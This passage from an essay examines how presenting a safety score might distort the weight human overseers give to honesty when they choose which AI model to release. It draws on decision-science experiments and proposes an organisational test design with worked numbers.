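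The employers were trying to earn money, so gender mattered to them mainly as a clue to performance. In a control experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told employers the candidate's second-round score, so they had nothing left to predict. The employers then hired candidates who fitted the stereotype about as often as those who did not (46% and 43%). The bias seems to have come from beliefs about performance. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates prompts more careful reasoning, or that the second candidate's score gives employers more evidence against the stereotype. Under either explanation, people relied less on a misleading clue, and the experiment does not show that they changed how much they valued anything.

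Comparison also helped by giving the number more weight, which was an improvement here because the score predicted performance. It could make things worse for an overseer who already gives a safety score too much weight. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants favoured the attribute with a number while looking at two options together. A company could instead use comparison to help with the value that has no score, by showing the overseer both models' answers to the same awkward question side by side and leaving the safety scores on another page.

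The main drawback is that the company needs a second option. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that employers can't always consider several promotions at once. Similarly, a company may have only one model ready for release.

### Labels that say what a number means

Labels such as "poor" and "excellent" can help people use unfamiliar numbers, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids. In four experiments reported in *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), the psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues added boundary lines and labels to graphs of health-care quality. People then used the quality figures more, and those less skilled with numbers also relied less on feelings unrelated to the decision.

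Slides by Peters on the National Cancer Institute's website (2020) show one such display. It gives the costs of six health plans and their members' satisfaction scores out of 100. Lines at 60, 70 and 80 divide the scores into poor, fair, good and excellent.

These experiments show that labels can change how much a number counts. Some of the change could be in people's beliefs, as with the ratings of Jane's exam scores.

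A label gives extra influence to the value it describes. A green "excellent" beside the safety score would probably make safety count for even more. To make honesty count for more, the company would have to label the honesty score, perhaps with "bluffs more than most models our testers have tried". But even such a comparison can have side effects. *"R" you getting this?* notes that telling patients whether their risk is above or below average may influence their attitudes to treatment in undesirable ways.

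Labels also exaggerate small differences at a boundary. On Peters's scale, 68 is fair and 71 is good, but 71 and 78 have the same label. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar jump among veterinary radiologists examining X-rays of dogs. An AI system showed its percentage confidence that each of 33 findings was present, and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw this information from the start reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated at 55% to 59%, and 48% of those it rated at 60% to 65%. The triangle added very little information, since the percentage was already on the screen.

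A company can also define which score differences are too small to matter. *Categorizing High and Low Performance in Quality Reports*, guidance from the American health agency AHRQ, points out that very small differences can be statistically significant in a large sample but have little clinical meaning. Likewise, a difference in scores on a safety test with 100,000 questions can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

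### Judging before seeing the score

A score can't influence a judgment that someone makes before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of this timing with 19 radiologists. Eleven saw the AI system's output from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing it.

| | AI output shown from the start | AI output shown after a first diagnosis |
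|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct diagnoses | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Willingness to use such a tool at work, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Judging first took no more time on average, but it made the radiologists less receptive to the AI. The eight who judged first changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's flags. They may have missed some good advice, since the AI was right 94% of the time. With so few radiologists, most of the differences in the table could be due to chance, including those in accuracy and usefulness.

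Other experiments have had mixed results on whether this order makes people more accurate. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians did best when AI advice came after their own diagnosis, apparently because they had studied the case more thoroughly and could better tell good advice from bad. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found no such gain in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one of their experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, which was not reliably different from their accuracy when they saw the AI's answer from the start. With this method, a person who makes the same mistake as the AI gets no warning.

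Judging a case before seeing an AI's advice may help only until people see the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of fictional defendants in three cases, one of which an AI system got wrong. In that case, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's answer judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. When the first group then saw the wrong answer and could confirm or change their own, only 43% gave the right one, which was not reliably better than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's answer first. People who had not seen the AI's answers also did worse on the two cases it got right. Of these people, 35% judged both cases correctly, compared with 63% of those who had seen its answers.

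In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose never showing people the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Using data from ten earlier experiments, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who saw its advice accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

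All these tasks had a right answer, so the experiments show effects on accuracy and on reliance on advice, but not on the weight people give to different values. Berger and colleagues' method would also be awkward for a choice between safety and honesty, because the AI would have to choose a model too, and its choice would depend on weights that someone had built into it.

Judging before seeing the score could still help an overseer notice a change in her weights if she recorded how the options compare on each value as well as her choice. Suppose she writes down that A leads B by 2 points on safety and trails by 3 on honesty, and picks B. The safety score then confirms the lead of 2, but she now prefers A. If she still thinks A trails by 3 on honesty, her notes show that she has learned nothing to justify the switch, and a colleague can ask her why safety now counts for more.

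### Fixing weights or minimum standards in advance

An overseer who commits to her weights before seeing any model's score has less room to change them afterwards. This timing may matter, since *How do consumers respond when presented with novel doctor performance information?* reports that people who were better at making decisions were more likely to lower the importance they gave to safety and bedside manner after seeing information about doctors' quality. These people may have been learning what they wanted, but a company that records people's weights only at the end can't tell whether that happened.

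Swing weighting sets weights by taking account of how much the options differ on each value. Suppose the company has several candidate models. They refuse between 90% and 98% of dangerous requests, and their honesty ranges from often defending invented facts to nearly always admitting when they don't know. The overseer knows these ranges but not which model is which. She imagines a model that is worst on both values and asks herself which value she would rather raise from worst to best.

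She chooses honesty and gives that improvement, or "swing", 100 points. She thinks the swing in safety is worth 60% as much, so she gives it 60 points. Dividing each by the total of 160 gives weights of 62.5% for honesty and 37.5% for safety.

She then scores each model on each value from 0 (the worst candidate) to 100 (the best). A refuses 98% of dangerous requests, so it gets 100 for safety, and she gives it 40 for honesty based on the testers' notes. B refuses 92%, so it gets 25 for safety, and she gives it 90 for honesty. A's total is 0.375 × 100 + 0.625 × 40 = 62.5. B's is 0.375 × 25 + 0.625 × 90 = 65.6, so B wins. If she had called safety and honesty equally important and given each 50%, A would have won by 70 to 57.5.

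If every candidate refused between 96% and 98% of dangerous requests, the safety swing would be a quarter as large. If each percentage point is still worth the same to her, the swing should get 15 points instead of 60, and the weight of safety should fall to 15/115, or 13%.

Fischer's experiments give this method some support, but he did not test whether weights set this way stay the same once people see a prominent score.

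A minimum standard for honesty rules out any model that falls below it, even one whose high safety score could make up for the failure in a weighted total. OpenAI's promise to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour is a looser version of this, with no fixed threshold.

Rules written in advance can also miss something important. Dietz has built a prototype in which experts list the information that an AI system's answer must have, should have or should avoid. Another AI system then checks the answers against the list. She cites research showing that people refine their standards as they work, which may partly reflect what they learn, so her tool lets experts adjust the weights after seeing how the systems rank. They can then correct a bad rule, but the scores could also influence the weights again. A company could require a written reason for each change and apply the change to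 every model. Dietz has not tested whether her tool keeps people's weights stable.

### A test that an organisation could run

A company could test whether a score changes its own overseers' weights. Suppose it has 60 overseers and 50 pairs of past models. It randomly chooses 40 people to make decisions and 20 to estimate how far one model leads the other on safety and on honesty. Everyone reads the same testers' notes and the same description of the safety results in words, and a random half of each group also sees the safety scores. The company should assign the scores by person, not by pair, because seeing a score in one case could affect someone's judgment in the next.

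The deciders choose between the models in all 50 pairs before anyone asks about their beliefs. They then see some of the pairs again in the same format and estimate the two leads. Their estimates may partly be attempts to justify their choices, so the company also needs estimates from people who made no decisions. The two groups should have the same pay and equally good reasons to study the scores. The company shouldn't rely on ratings of importance, since people can give every value the top rating.

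For the deciders in each condition, the company fits

log-odds of choosing A = a + b_s × (A's lead on safety) + b_h × (A's lead on honesty)

The leads are the ones people believed in. The ratio b_s / b_h is the weight of safety relative to honesty. It matters because people who decide more consistently have larger values of both b_s and b_h than less consistent people who make the same trade-off.

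| Invented result | b_s | b_h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| With the score, if people are only more consistent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| With the score, if safety has gained weight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Noisy measures of belief could produce the last row by themselves. Random error in the reported leads makes a coefficient look smaller than it is. Suppose all the true coefficients are 1, with or without the score. If the error in people's reports has the same variance as their real beliefs, each estimate will be about 0.5. People who can see a safety score may report their beliefs about safety more precisely. If that cuts the variance of the error to a quarter of the variance in real beliefs, the estimate of b_s will be about 0.8. The ratio would then rise to 1.6, although nobody's weights had changed.

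To estimate the error, the company could ask some of the belief questions again a few days later and see how much the answers differ. It should also make people enter an answer instead of showing them a default. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, each radiologist's estimate started at 0%, and about three quarters of the estimates stayed there. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were certain a finding was absent or had not moved the slider for some other reason.

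The other main threat is a small sample. Twenty deciders in each condition would make 1,000 choices, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1, those 1,000 choices give only about as much information as 170 independent ones. If about half the choices go to A, the difference between the two conditions will have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, so the company could easily miss a shift of 8 points. Doubling the number of deciders would raise the 170 to about 340, while giving each decider another 50 pairs would raise it only to about 180.

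The company could make a shift easier to detect by choosing pairs that are close calls, as Bohnet and colleagues did with their candidates, but the result would then exaggerate how often the score changes ordinary decisions. To also test a remedy, the company would need a third condition, such as one where people see the safety score beside the testers' ratings of honesty. Few companies have enough people approving models to run three conditions, so several might have to run the test together.
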